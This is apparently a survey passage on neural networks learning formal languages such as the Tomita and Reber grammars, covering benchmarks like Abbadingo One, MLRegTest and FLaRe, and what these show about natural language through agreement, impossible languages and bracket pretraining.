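TP is the number of valid strings that the network accepts, FP the number of invalid strings it accepts, and FN the number of valid strings it rejects. A network that rejects everything has an F1 of 0. The network above accepted nine of the 11 valid strings and no invalid ones, so its F1 is 0.90. But F1 can also mislead, because a network that accepts everything scores 0.67 if half the test strings are valid.

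Weiss and colleagues tested on equal numbers of valid and invalid strings, so a network that always gives the same answer scores only 50%. But language 1 has only one valid string of each length, so half of a large balanced test set for it consists of a few strings repeated many times.

### One name, several definitions

Published state counts for the Tomita languages differ. Lang and colleagues give five as the largest number of states. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gives four, which is correct if the trap state is left out. Wang and colleagues (2018) give a range of three to six, but the correct range is two to five. They may have counted an extra state for the end marker that their networks read.

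The rules also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues' table correctly defines language 4 as the strings without 000, but their text later equates it with the strings without 111. Merrill and Tsilivis mention that definitions differ slightly, and their own table swaps the two symbols in language 4 but not in language 1. This slip is harmless because swapping 0 and 1 throughout a language doesn't change how hard it is.

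Mistakes about language 3 matter more. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) gives the rule that an odd run of 1s must be followed by an even run of 0s. This common misreading admits too many strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) reverses the symbols and forbids any substring with an odd number of 0s followed by an odd number of 1s. Taken literally, that rules out 01 and leaves only strings of the form 1\*0\*, and there are just 66 of these up to length 10. The authors presumably meant complete runs, and their programs may have used the right automaton, but a reader cannot tell from the printed rule whether they did.

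### Training and test strings

Two papers can use the same rule but set very different tasks. Watrous and Kuhn tested every string up to length 10. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 16 symbols, excluded the shortest ones for most languages, and repeated valid strings in the training data for languages 1, 2 and 7. The 2020 study used maximum lengths of 22 to 35 symbols, depending on the language, and between 800 and 1,750 training strings.

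More recent papers make their own choices about which languages to use and how to generate strings. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* uses only languages 3 and 7, and adjusts the symbol probabilities so that about half the strings end within 100 symbols. Most strings would be very short if 0, 1 and the end marker were equally likely wherever they are legal. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) generates strings by simulating each automaton, and for language 6 it oversamples valid strings by a factor of four and invalid ones by a factor of two.

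Generating strings carelessly can make a task much easier than it looks. Van der Poel and colleagues give the example of 20-letter strings that must contain aa, written in an alphabet of 64 letters. Suppose a program picks each letter at random from those that still allow a valid string. The chance of writing aa at any given point is only 1 in 4,096, so the program almost always reaches the last few letters without it and then has to write it. In more than 99% of the strings, aa first appears among the last three letters, so a network could pass by checking only those. Van der Poel and colleagues avoided this by making all valid strings of a given length equally likely.

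### The Abbadingo One competition

Lang and Pearlmutter organised Abbadingo One to test how well learning algorithms cope with large automata and sparse data. They generated random automata of about 64, 128, 256 and 512 states, and decided by a coin toss whether each state accepted, so valid strings were not rare. For each size they set three challenges with different amounts of training data, twelve in all.

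| States | Most data | Middle | Least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478 strings | 2,499 | 1,521 |
| 128 | 10,723 | 7,553 | 4,382 |
| 256 | 28,413 | 19,834 | 11,255 |
| 512 | 87,500 | 60,000 | 32,500 |

Entrants had to label 1,800 new strings for each problem with at least 99% accuracy. The competition's server reported only whether an entry had passed. If it had returned a score, entrants could have fitted their programs to the test by repeatedly changing them and keeping whatever raised the score.

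Entrants solved nine of the twelve problems, all with search or state-merging programs rather than neural networks. Rodney Price's winning program started from a prefix tree of the training strings, as Merrill and Tsilivis's extraction method does, but it had no hidden states to compare. For each possible merge, it counted how many pairs of known labels had to agree for the merge to be valid. It rejected any merge in which a pair conflicted, then made the remaining merge with the most agreeing pairs.

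Sparse data makes wrong merges harder to detect. If a wrong merge has an even chance of failing each comparison, it passes ten comparisons about once in a thousand times. Building a 64-state automaton takes up to 65 merges, and with ten comparisons behind each, the chance that all are right is about 94%. In the 64-state problem with the least data, the best first merge had only five comparisons behind it. If every merge had only five, the chance that all are right would be about 13%. Hugues Juillé solved that 64-state problem by combining Price's method with a search over the first few merges. The three larger problems with the least data remained unsolved at the end of the competition.

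### MLRegTest

Van der Poel and colleagues built MLRegTest to find out which kinds of regular language are hard for networks. It has 1,800 languages in 16 classes, with alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 letters and minimal automata of 2 to 613 states. A program checked that each language belongs to its class and not to a simpler one. There are fewer than 1,800 independent cases, however, because the languages in each class are variations on ten basic patterns.

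The researchers trained 21,600 networks of four types on strings of 20 to 29 letters and gave each network four tests. Two tests used random valid and invalid strings, and two used near misses, which are pairs of one valid and one invalid string that differ by a single edit. Guessing would score 50% on all four.

| Length of test strings | Random strings | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 letters | 94.4% | 78.1% |
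| 31–50 letters | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Near misses reduced accuracy by about 16 points and longer strings by about five. But the longer strings were less than twice as long as the training strings, so this was a mild test of length generalisation.

Pollack's network for language 1 shows why random strings are too easy. It wrongly accepted strings with a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. Fewer than 1% of random binary strings end in seven or more 1s, so a random test would hardly ever have caught the error. For languages 5 and 6, however, testing on near misses adds little, because every invalid string is already one edit away from a valid one. MLRegTest's simplest counting languages fit this pattern, since longer strings reduced accuracy on them more than near misses did.

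The size of the minimal automaton was a poor predictor of difficulty. Its rank correlation with accuracy was only −0.10, where −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as automata grow. The strongest correlation, about −0.50, was for GRUs trained on the largest data sets and tested on near misses of the same length. Automaton size may matter more once a network has enough data to learn most of the pattern.

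Languages that require counting modulo a number were the hardest. Average accuracy was 77% and 78% on the two classes that contain them, and between 81% and 88% on the others. Accuracy was also lower with small alphabets, at 81% for four letters and 86% for 64. Tomita's languages use only two letters. Accuracy was highest on the star-free class, although that class should be harder than several of the others. Van der Poel and colleagues suspect that they happened to choose easy examples for it.

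The low scores for counting may be partly due to the training data. MLRegTest has no training strings shorter than 20 letters, whereas the early experiments on Tomita's languages succeeded by starting with the shortest strings. Van der Poel and colleagues also raise this possibility, because an earlier study found that recurrent networks trained on shorter strings could learn to count in this way.

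### Recognition as the task

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that many experiments train networks to predict symbols or transform strings, then draw conclusions about which languages the networks can recognise. Their benchmark, FLaRe, trains networks to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, some regular and some more complex. Half the candidates for invalid strings are random, and half are valid strings with a few random edits. Training strings have up to 40 symbols and test strings up to 500.

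The task that networks are trained on can reverse which architecture does better. One of the languages, Even Pairs, contains the binary strings that begin and end with the same symbol. When Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to output the answer as a string, recurrent networks excelled and transformers struggled. In FLaRe, transformers averaged 99%, LSTMs 83% and simple recurrent networks 60%. The networks in the two studies also differed, for example in their number of layers, so the change of task may not be the only cause.

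FLaRe's scores also depend on how the networks are chosen. On parity, simple recurrent networks averaged 71% over ten runs, but the best of 40 runs reached 100%. Picking the best run may not explain the whole difference, because the 40 runs also used longer strings to decide when to stop training. The average shows what training usually finds, while the best run is better evidence of what the network can represent. For the averages, Butoi and colleagues chose the training objective that did best on the test set itself, a practice that Abbadingo's pass-or-fail server was designed to prevent.

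Even when a test uses edited strings, a network can score well without learning the full rule. In one task, a string lists moves around a ring of five places and ends with the final position. All three types of network reached 93% at best and had trouble with strings in the right format that ended in the wrong digit, so they may have reached that score largely by checking the format.

FLaRe's way of choosing valid strings would also work badly for some Tomita languages. It gives every option at an automaton's state the same probability and then selects strings of the required length. In language 7, 0\*1\*0\*1\*, there are three options until the last block begins (0, 1 or stop) and only two afterwards (1 or stop). Each symbol in the last block therefore has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3, which strongly favours strings with a long last block. In a string of 100 symbols, an average of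 only about eight would come before the last block, compared with about 75 if all valid strings were equally likely.

### Learning the probabilities of random automata

Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, studied 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. Each automaton had a probability for every transition and for stopping at every state. They generated 20,000 strings from each automaton and trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers to predict the next symbol. Every string had some chance of occurring, so the networks had to learn how likely each string was rather than which strings to reject.

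They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum covers all strings y, p is the automaton's probability for a string and q is the network's. It is 0 when the two always agree. A regression then estimated how much the divergence changes when a property increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Property | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
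|---|---|---|
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Expected string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Entropy (randomness) of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the network's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

An automaton's rank measures how many independent patterns underlie the next-symbol probabilities of its states. If an automaton has 16 states but a rank of 2, the scores behind all 16 sets of probabilities are mixtures of the same two patterns. Borenstein and colleagues proved that a network needs a hidden state at least as large as the rank to match the automaton exactly. As in MLRegTest, the number of states had a much smaller effect than other properties.

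The effect of length is partly built into the measure. The divergence for a whole string is the sum of the expected divergences at each symbol, so a network that makes the same small error at every step gets a worse score on longer strings. The result for rank is stronger because the researchers controlled rank directly, creating up to eight versions of each automaton with the same states and transitions but different ranks. They did not control length or entropy in this way.

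### Do these correlations show causes?

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, tested whether such correlations can mislead. They asked how a network's error on one part of an automaton, such as a symbol, depends on how often that part occurs in the training data. Researchers usually generate data from many automata, count the occurrences and compare the counts with the errors. But automata that rarely produce a symbol may also differ in other ways that make them easier or harder to learn.

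Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore set the count themselves. Suppose a generator writes a with probability 0.3, writes b with probability 0.3, and stops with probability 0.4. Their method replaces each probability with a list whose first entry is for zero a's, the second for one a, and so on. Writing a becomes (0, 0.3), writing b becomes (0.3, 0), and stopping becomes (0.4, 0). To multiply two lists v and u, one adds up the counts:

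(v · u)ₙ = v₀uₙ + v₁uₙ₋₁ + … + vₙu₀

For the string ab, the product is the list (0, 0.036), which means that the string has one a and a probability of 0.036. Adding the lists for all strings gives the probability of each number of a's, such as 0.571 for none and 0.245 for one. The program uses these probabilities to set how many a's each string should have so that the total across the strings is right. It then writes each string symbol by symbol, weighting every choice by the chance that the rest of the string will contain exactly the number of a's still needed. The method can produce 500 strings with exactly 50 a's in total, although this generator would normally produce about 375.

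In the largest experiment, the researchers generated 952 random automata with 50 states and ten symbols, and set the counts for 97 of them. With the usual approach, the error on a symbol first rose as the symbol became more common, peaked at about 250 occurrences and then fell. When the researchers set the count, the error fell from the start. The rise came from the choice of automata, because those that naturally produced few of the target symbols were easier to learn. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the probabilities of a single 40-state automaton. The two approaches still gave errors that differed by about a factor of ten at some states and low counts.

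Setting the count separates it from the choice of automaton, but not from everything else in the data. In the example above, 500 strings with only 50 a's would also contain about 236 b's instead of 375, so the strings would be shorter. The experiments show that a correlation across random automata can have the wrong sign, but they don't test Borenstein and colleagues' results for rank or entropy.

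### Checking a method against a known answer

The small size of Tomita's automata helps in testing automaton extraction. Wang and colleagues point out that with real data, nobody may know the right automaton or even whether one exists, which makes an extracted automaton hard to judge. With a Tomita language, one can compare the extracted automaton with the correct one exactly. A program runs both automata side by side and lists every pair of states they can reach together. If the two states in each pair agree on whether to accept, the automata give the same answer on every string. With five states in one automaton and 100 in the other, there are at most 500 pairs to check.

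Researchers still use the languages in this way. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) uses them to check automata extracted from networks with discrete states before turning to other tasks. When a method fails on such small automata, as Koul and colleagues' method did on language 6, the failure is a clear warning. Success is weaker evidence that a method will scale, because dividing the hidden states into boxes worked on small networks but failed on larger ones.

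## What do small grammars show about natural language?

The symbols of a Reber or Tomita string have no meaning, so a network can use only their order. Tomita strings use two different symbols and Reber strings use five, while the language models described below have vocabularies of 10,000 words or more. Experimenters usually give each branch of a small grammar the same probability, so every rule comes up often, whereas many words and constructions are rare in real text. A word such as "need" can be a noun or a verb, but an X is always the same letter. Sentences can also have clauses nested inside other clauses to any depth, which is impossible in Reber and Tomita strings.

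Researchers have used small grammars to draw conclusions about natural language. Some infer that a network that learns a small grammar could also learn a natural language, or that a network that fails on the grammar could not. Some also infer that a mechanism found in a small network operates in a language model. Any of these inferences can be wrong while the others are right, so each needs its own test.

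### Is English a regular language?

Noam Chomsky argued in 1956 that no finite automaton can describe English. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) summarise the reason in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*: an automaton would need infinitely many states to represent how clauses nest. For example, "The man the woman knew smiled" is grammatical, and so in principle is "The man the woman the woman knew knew smiled". A string made of "the man", m copies of "the woman", n copies of "knew", and "smiled", in that order, is grammatical only if m = n. No finite automaton can check this, for the same reason that none can recognise aⁿbⁿ.

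Stuart Shieber showed in 1985 that Swiss German goes beyond context-free languages too. In some of its subordinate clauses, the nouns all come before the verbs, and the verbs follow the same order as their nouns, roughly as in "that we the children Hans the house let help paint". Each verb determines the case of its noun. A clause can therefore have m accusative nouns and n dative nouns, followed by m verbs that take the accusative and n that take the dative. This pattern, aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, is too complex for a machine with one stack. Hu and colleagues note that few constructions are like this, and that regular languages can describe most sound patterns and word forms.

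People rarely nest clauses deeply, however, and *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found limits on the depth. If nesting stops at depth d, an automaton can match verbs to their subjects with one state for each possible list of singular and plural subjects still waiting for a verb. There are 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 such lists, or 15 for three levels and 2,047 for ten. A finite automaton could therefore cover the sentences people use. But it would need a separate copy of the rules for a relative clause for each list, just as the automaton for the embedded Reber grammar needs two copies of the same diagram. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition prefer to describe the rules once and attribute the limit on depth to memory.

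### Does success on a grammar carry over to real sentences?

Subject–verb agreement lets researchers test networks on real text much as they do on the embedded Reber grammar. Nobody has a complete grammar of English, but a verb's subject determines whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

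Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units on about 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia. The network read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. It was wrong on 0.83% of 1.21 million other sentences. Most of these sentences were easy, though, since a network that saw only the common nouns was wrong on just 4.2% of them.

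Attractors made the task much harder. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to about 6% for the full network and 46% for the nouns-only network. With four attractors, the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time. Relative clauses without "that" or a similar word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", raised its error rate to 25% even with a single attractor, so the network apparently relied on such words to detect a clause.

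These networks had trained on the agreement task itself. An LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained instead to predict the next word made eight times as many errors overall. With one attractor, it was wrong 32.6% of the time, and a Google language model with more than 300 times as many units was wrong 28.5% of the time. With four attractors, even the Google model did worse than a program that always chooses the singular. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is not enough to learn agreement.

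LSTMs had long been able to learn the embedded Reber grammar, and Elman's network had handled relative clauses in his small English-like language, but neither success had carried over to these language models. One likely reason is that relative clauses were common in Elman's training data, while long-distance agreement is rare in real text.

Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) got much better results from next-word prediction in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages, then tested them on sentences with at least three words between the two words that must agree. They also made nonsense versions of these sentences by replacing nouns, verbs and other content words with random words of the same grammatical form, as in "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".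 This removes most of the statistical hints that meaning could supply, which are like the hints that helped the network trained on biased Reber strings.

| Language | Real test sentences | LSTM, real | LSTM, nonsense | LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | Always the commoner form, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 54.1% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
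| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 63.1% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 85.7% | 54.0% |

Italian speakers chose the right form in 94.5% of the real sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, only about three points more than the LSTM. The network had therefore learned something about agreement that does not depend on meaning. But the table is weaker evidence that it followed sentence structure over long distances. In Hebrew and Russian, an LSTM limited to five words did almost as well as the full LSTM on nonsense sentences, which was possible because an average of only about four words separated the two agreeing words.

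Gulordava and colleagues also tested their English network on the sentences of Linzen and colleagues. It did far better than the earlier language models and almost as well as the network trained specifically on agreement. Training on next-word prediction can therefore be enough to learn agreement, and the earlier failure was specific to the networks tested. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning but did not determine which difference between the networks mattered. Size alone cannot explain the improvement, since the Google model was much larger than theirs.

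According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), LSTMs still did poorly on nested clauses, even in sentences with only one clause inside another, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims".

### Does failure on a grammar predict failure with language?

Transformers are the clearest evidence that a network can write fluent text even if it fails on some small formal languages. They usually fail to learn parity and Tomita's languages 3, 5 and 6, yet most current language models are transformers. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that people now almost take it for granted that such models produce grammatical sentences.

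These failures matter little for ordinary text because English has no rule that depends on whether a sentence contains an odd or even number of some word. Grazzi and colleagues changed their linear recurrent networks so that they could learn parity, and the change made little difference to how well the networks predicted ordinary text. Kallini and colleagues suggest that transformers' success with language, despite their limits on formal languages, might be evidence that human language needs only a fairly weak computational model.

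A failure on a small grammar is more informative about tasks that require the same kind of memory, such as tracking the order of several objects as they change places. Even then, either the architecture or the training could be at fault, as the two agreement studies show.

### Do language models use the same mechanisms?

Elman's network seemed to store the subject's number until the verb arrived, and Linzen and colleagues found something similar in their LSTM. In phrases such as "the toys of the boy", one unit stored the number of "toys". In "the toys that the boy", the same unit reset at "that" and stored the number of "boy", the subject of the next verb. When they made the phrases longer, this unit gradually stopped tracking the clause, although another unit still indicated that the network was inside one. So there is some evidence that recurrent networks use the mechanism found in a toy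 language on real sentences too.

Unlike recurrent networks, transformers don't have to preserve a subject's number in a single hidden state that each new word updates, because their attention mechanism can copy information directly from earlier positions. To trace this copying in GPT-2, a small transformer, Kallini and colleagues took a sentence with a singular subject and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence with a plural subject. Up to about the third layer, the replacement changed the predicted number only when made at the subject's position. In later layers, it did so only when made at the last position before the prediction.

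*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies a single attention head that carries the subject's number to the prediction in Pythia-1B, a larger transformer. Recurrent networks and transformers thus both represent the subject's number, but an explanation of how a recurrent network keeps it from fading does not apply to a transformer.

### Can language models learn impossible languages?

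Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in 2023 that programs such as ChatGPT learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. If so, the programs' success with English would reveal little about how people learn it. Their evidence was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks learned number agreement well even from unnatural text, such as partly reversed sentences.

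Kallini and colleagues tested the claim by applying artificial rules to real English. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on English and on versions with shuffled or reversed sentences. In another version, a marker for the verb's number came four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". They measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average bits of surprise per token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. English had the lowest perplexity and random shuffles the highest. Reversed sentences and displaced markers were only slightly harder than comparable English. The network learned to predict the displaced markers, but not as well as markers placed directly after the verb.

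Perplexity is a reasonable measure if the rearrangement of the text can be undone. A perfect predictor would then give a rearranged sentence the same probability as the original, so any difference in perplexity comes from the learner. A random shuffle cannot be undone, and it adds up to log₂(n!) bits of uncertainty to a sentence of n tokens, or 21.8 bits for ten tokens, whatever the learner. The largest difference that Kallini and colleagues found, which came from random shuffling, is therefore no evidence of a bias towards human language.

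Bowers and Mitchell (2025) similarly object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that random shuffles contain no structure to learn. They add that a fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many different languages, and that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects to the test with displaced markers. Linguists claim that when human languages move a word, its new position depends on phrases and never on counting words. The test compared moving the marker by four words with not moving it at all. A fairer comparison would be between a language that puts the marker after a whole phrase, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", and one that puts it four words after the verb, as in "He clean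 the bookshelf with glee S".

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages and six kinds of change. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The effect depended on the kind of change. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, while reversing whole sentences did so in only two. The study also used different training settings from the earlier experiment and divided text into tokens differently, which may have affected the results.

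Larger models have less difficulty with most of these languages. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each change raised perplexity above that of comparable English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +33.6% | +39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58.3% | +21.8% | +17.0% |
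| Part of the sentence reversed | +9.9% | +5.5% | +2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +2.2% | +1.2% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale, and suggest that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. Their figures suggest that earlier training is a more likely explanation for most of it. The smaller Qwen model has about four times as many parameters as GPT-2, but it had trained on 18 trillion tokens before the researchers fine-tuned it on the altered text. It could draw on that earlier training in English and had only the rearrangement to learn. Among the Qwen models, which had all had this earlier training, a 28-fold increase in size made a much smaller difference.

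It is also not clear that people would fail. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points out that in a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Hunter responds to such findings by arguing that adults in an experiment may use different mental abilities from the ones children use to acquire a language. The same doubt applies to Reber's experiments with letter strings.

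In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose changing the models, for example by weakening their memory for distant words, and checking whether they then separate possible from impossible languages better. They no longer treat the question as a pass-or-fail test. The results so far fit the suggestion by Kallini and colleagues in 2024 that models have a preference for text in which related words are close together. The results don't show that models divide possible from impossible languages in the same place as people do.

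### Training on brackets before text

Hu and colleagues tested directly whether learning a formal language helps a network learn a natural one. They trained transformers briefly on artificial strings and then on English web text. The most useful strings contained many kinds of brackets. Each kind had to balance, but different kinds could cross, so ([)] was valid. Recognising this language takes one counter for each kind of bracket and no stack.

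A transformer with one billion parameters reached a certain error after training on 1.63 billion tokens of English. When trained on strings of brackets first, it reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer, of which only about 0.03 billion were brackets. Replacing the brackets with extra English helped less. Random strings made the results worse, and so did strings in which each half repeats the other, so not every regular pattern helps. Strings with the same three-symbol statistics as the bracket strings also helped less than the bracket strings did, which suggests that matching brackets over long distances mattered.

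To see whether the network reused what it had learned, Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training the network on English, they switched off the other half. The network then predicted English better and distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than it did with a random half of its heads. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a resemblance between two separate networks.

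It is less certain what the shared mechanism does. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested the method on models with up to seven billion parameters. At three billion, on one mixture of training data, a model with bracket training did slightly better after 63 billion tokens than an ordinary one after 84 billion. The bracket training used about 1% of the computation. But the models showed a stable improvement in judging grammar in only one of 12 combinations of model size and data. They became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text in all 12, and this improvement was stable in seven.

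Predicting successive states of a cellular automaton, a warm-up task without nesting, helped almost as much as brackets. A task that required only remembering which symbols had appeared reduced later performance by seven points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful skill is finding a particular item far back in the text. They trained most configurations only once, but the difference between tasks is large. The embedded Reber grammar requires a simple form of the same skill, but neither study tried it as a warm-up or trained recurrent networks.

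### Which findings about recurrent networks still apply?

Findings that depend on passing one hidden state from symbol to symbol do not apply to transformers. These include the gradual loss of the first letter from the hidden state in the embedded Reber grammar, the fixed points and cycles in networks that learned parity, and the vanishing of error signals over many steps. Extraction methods that cluster hidden states need changes to work on transformers, but methods that only query the network still work. The limits on linear recurrent networks remain relevant to language models with linear recurrent layers.

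The order in which networks learn small grammars seems to carry over to natural language. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which transformer language models learned the statistics of short sequences before those of longer ones, as the Reber networks did.

Average scores can hide rare failures on both small grammars and natural language, as they did with the last letter of embedded Reber strings and with sentences that have several attractors. Fluent text from a current language model can hide failures in the same way, because most sentences are easy. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* points out that language models still have difficulty with agreement in complex sentences, which people also find difficult, and that the models may be using specific patterns instead of a general rule.
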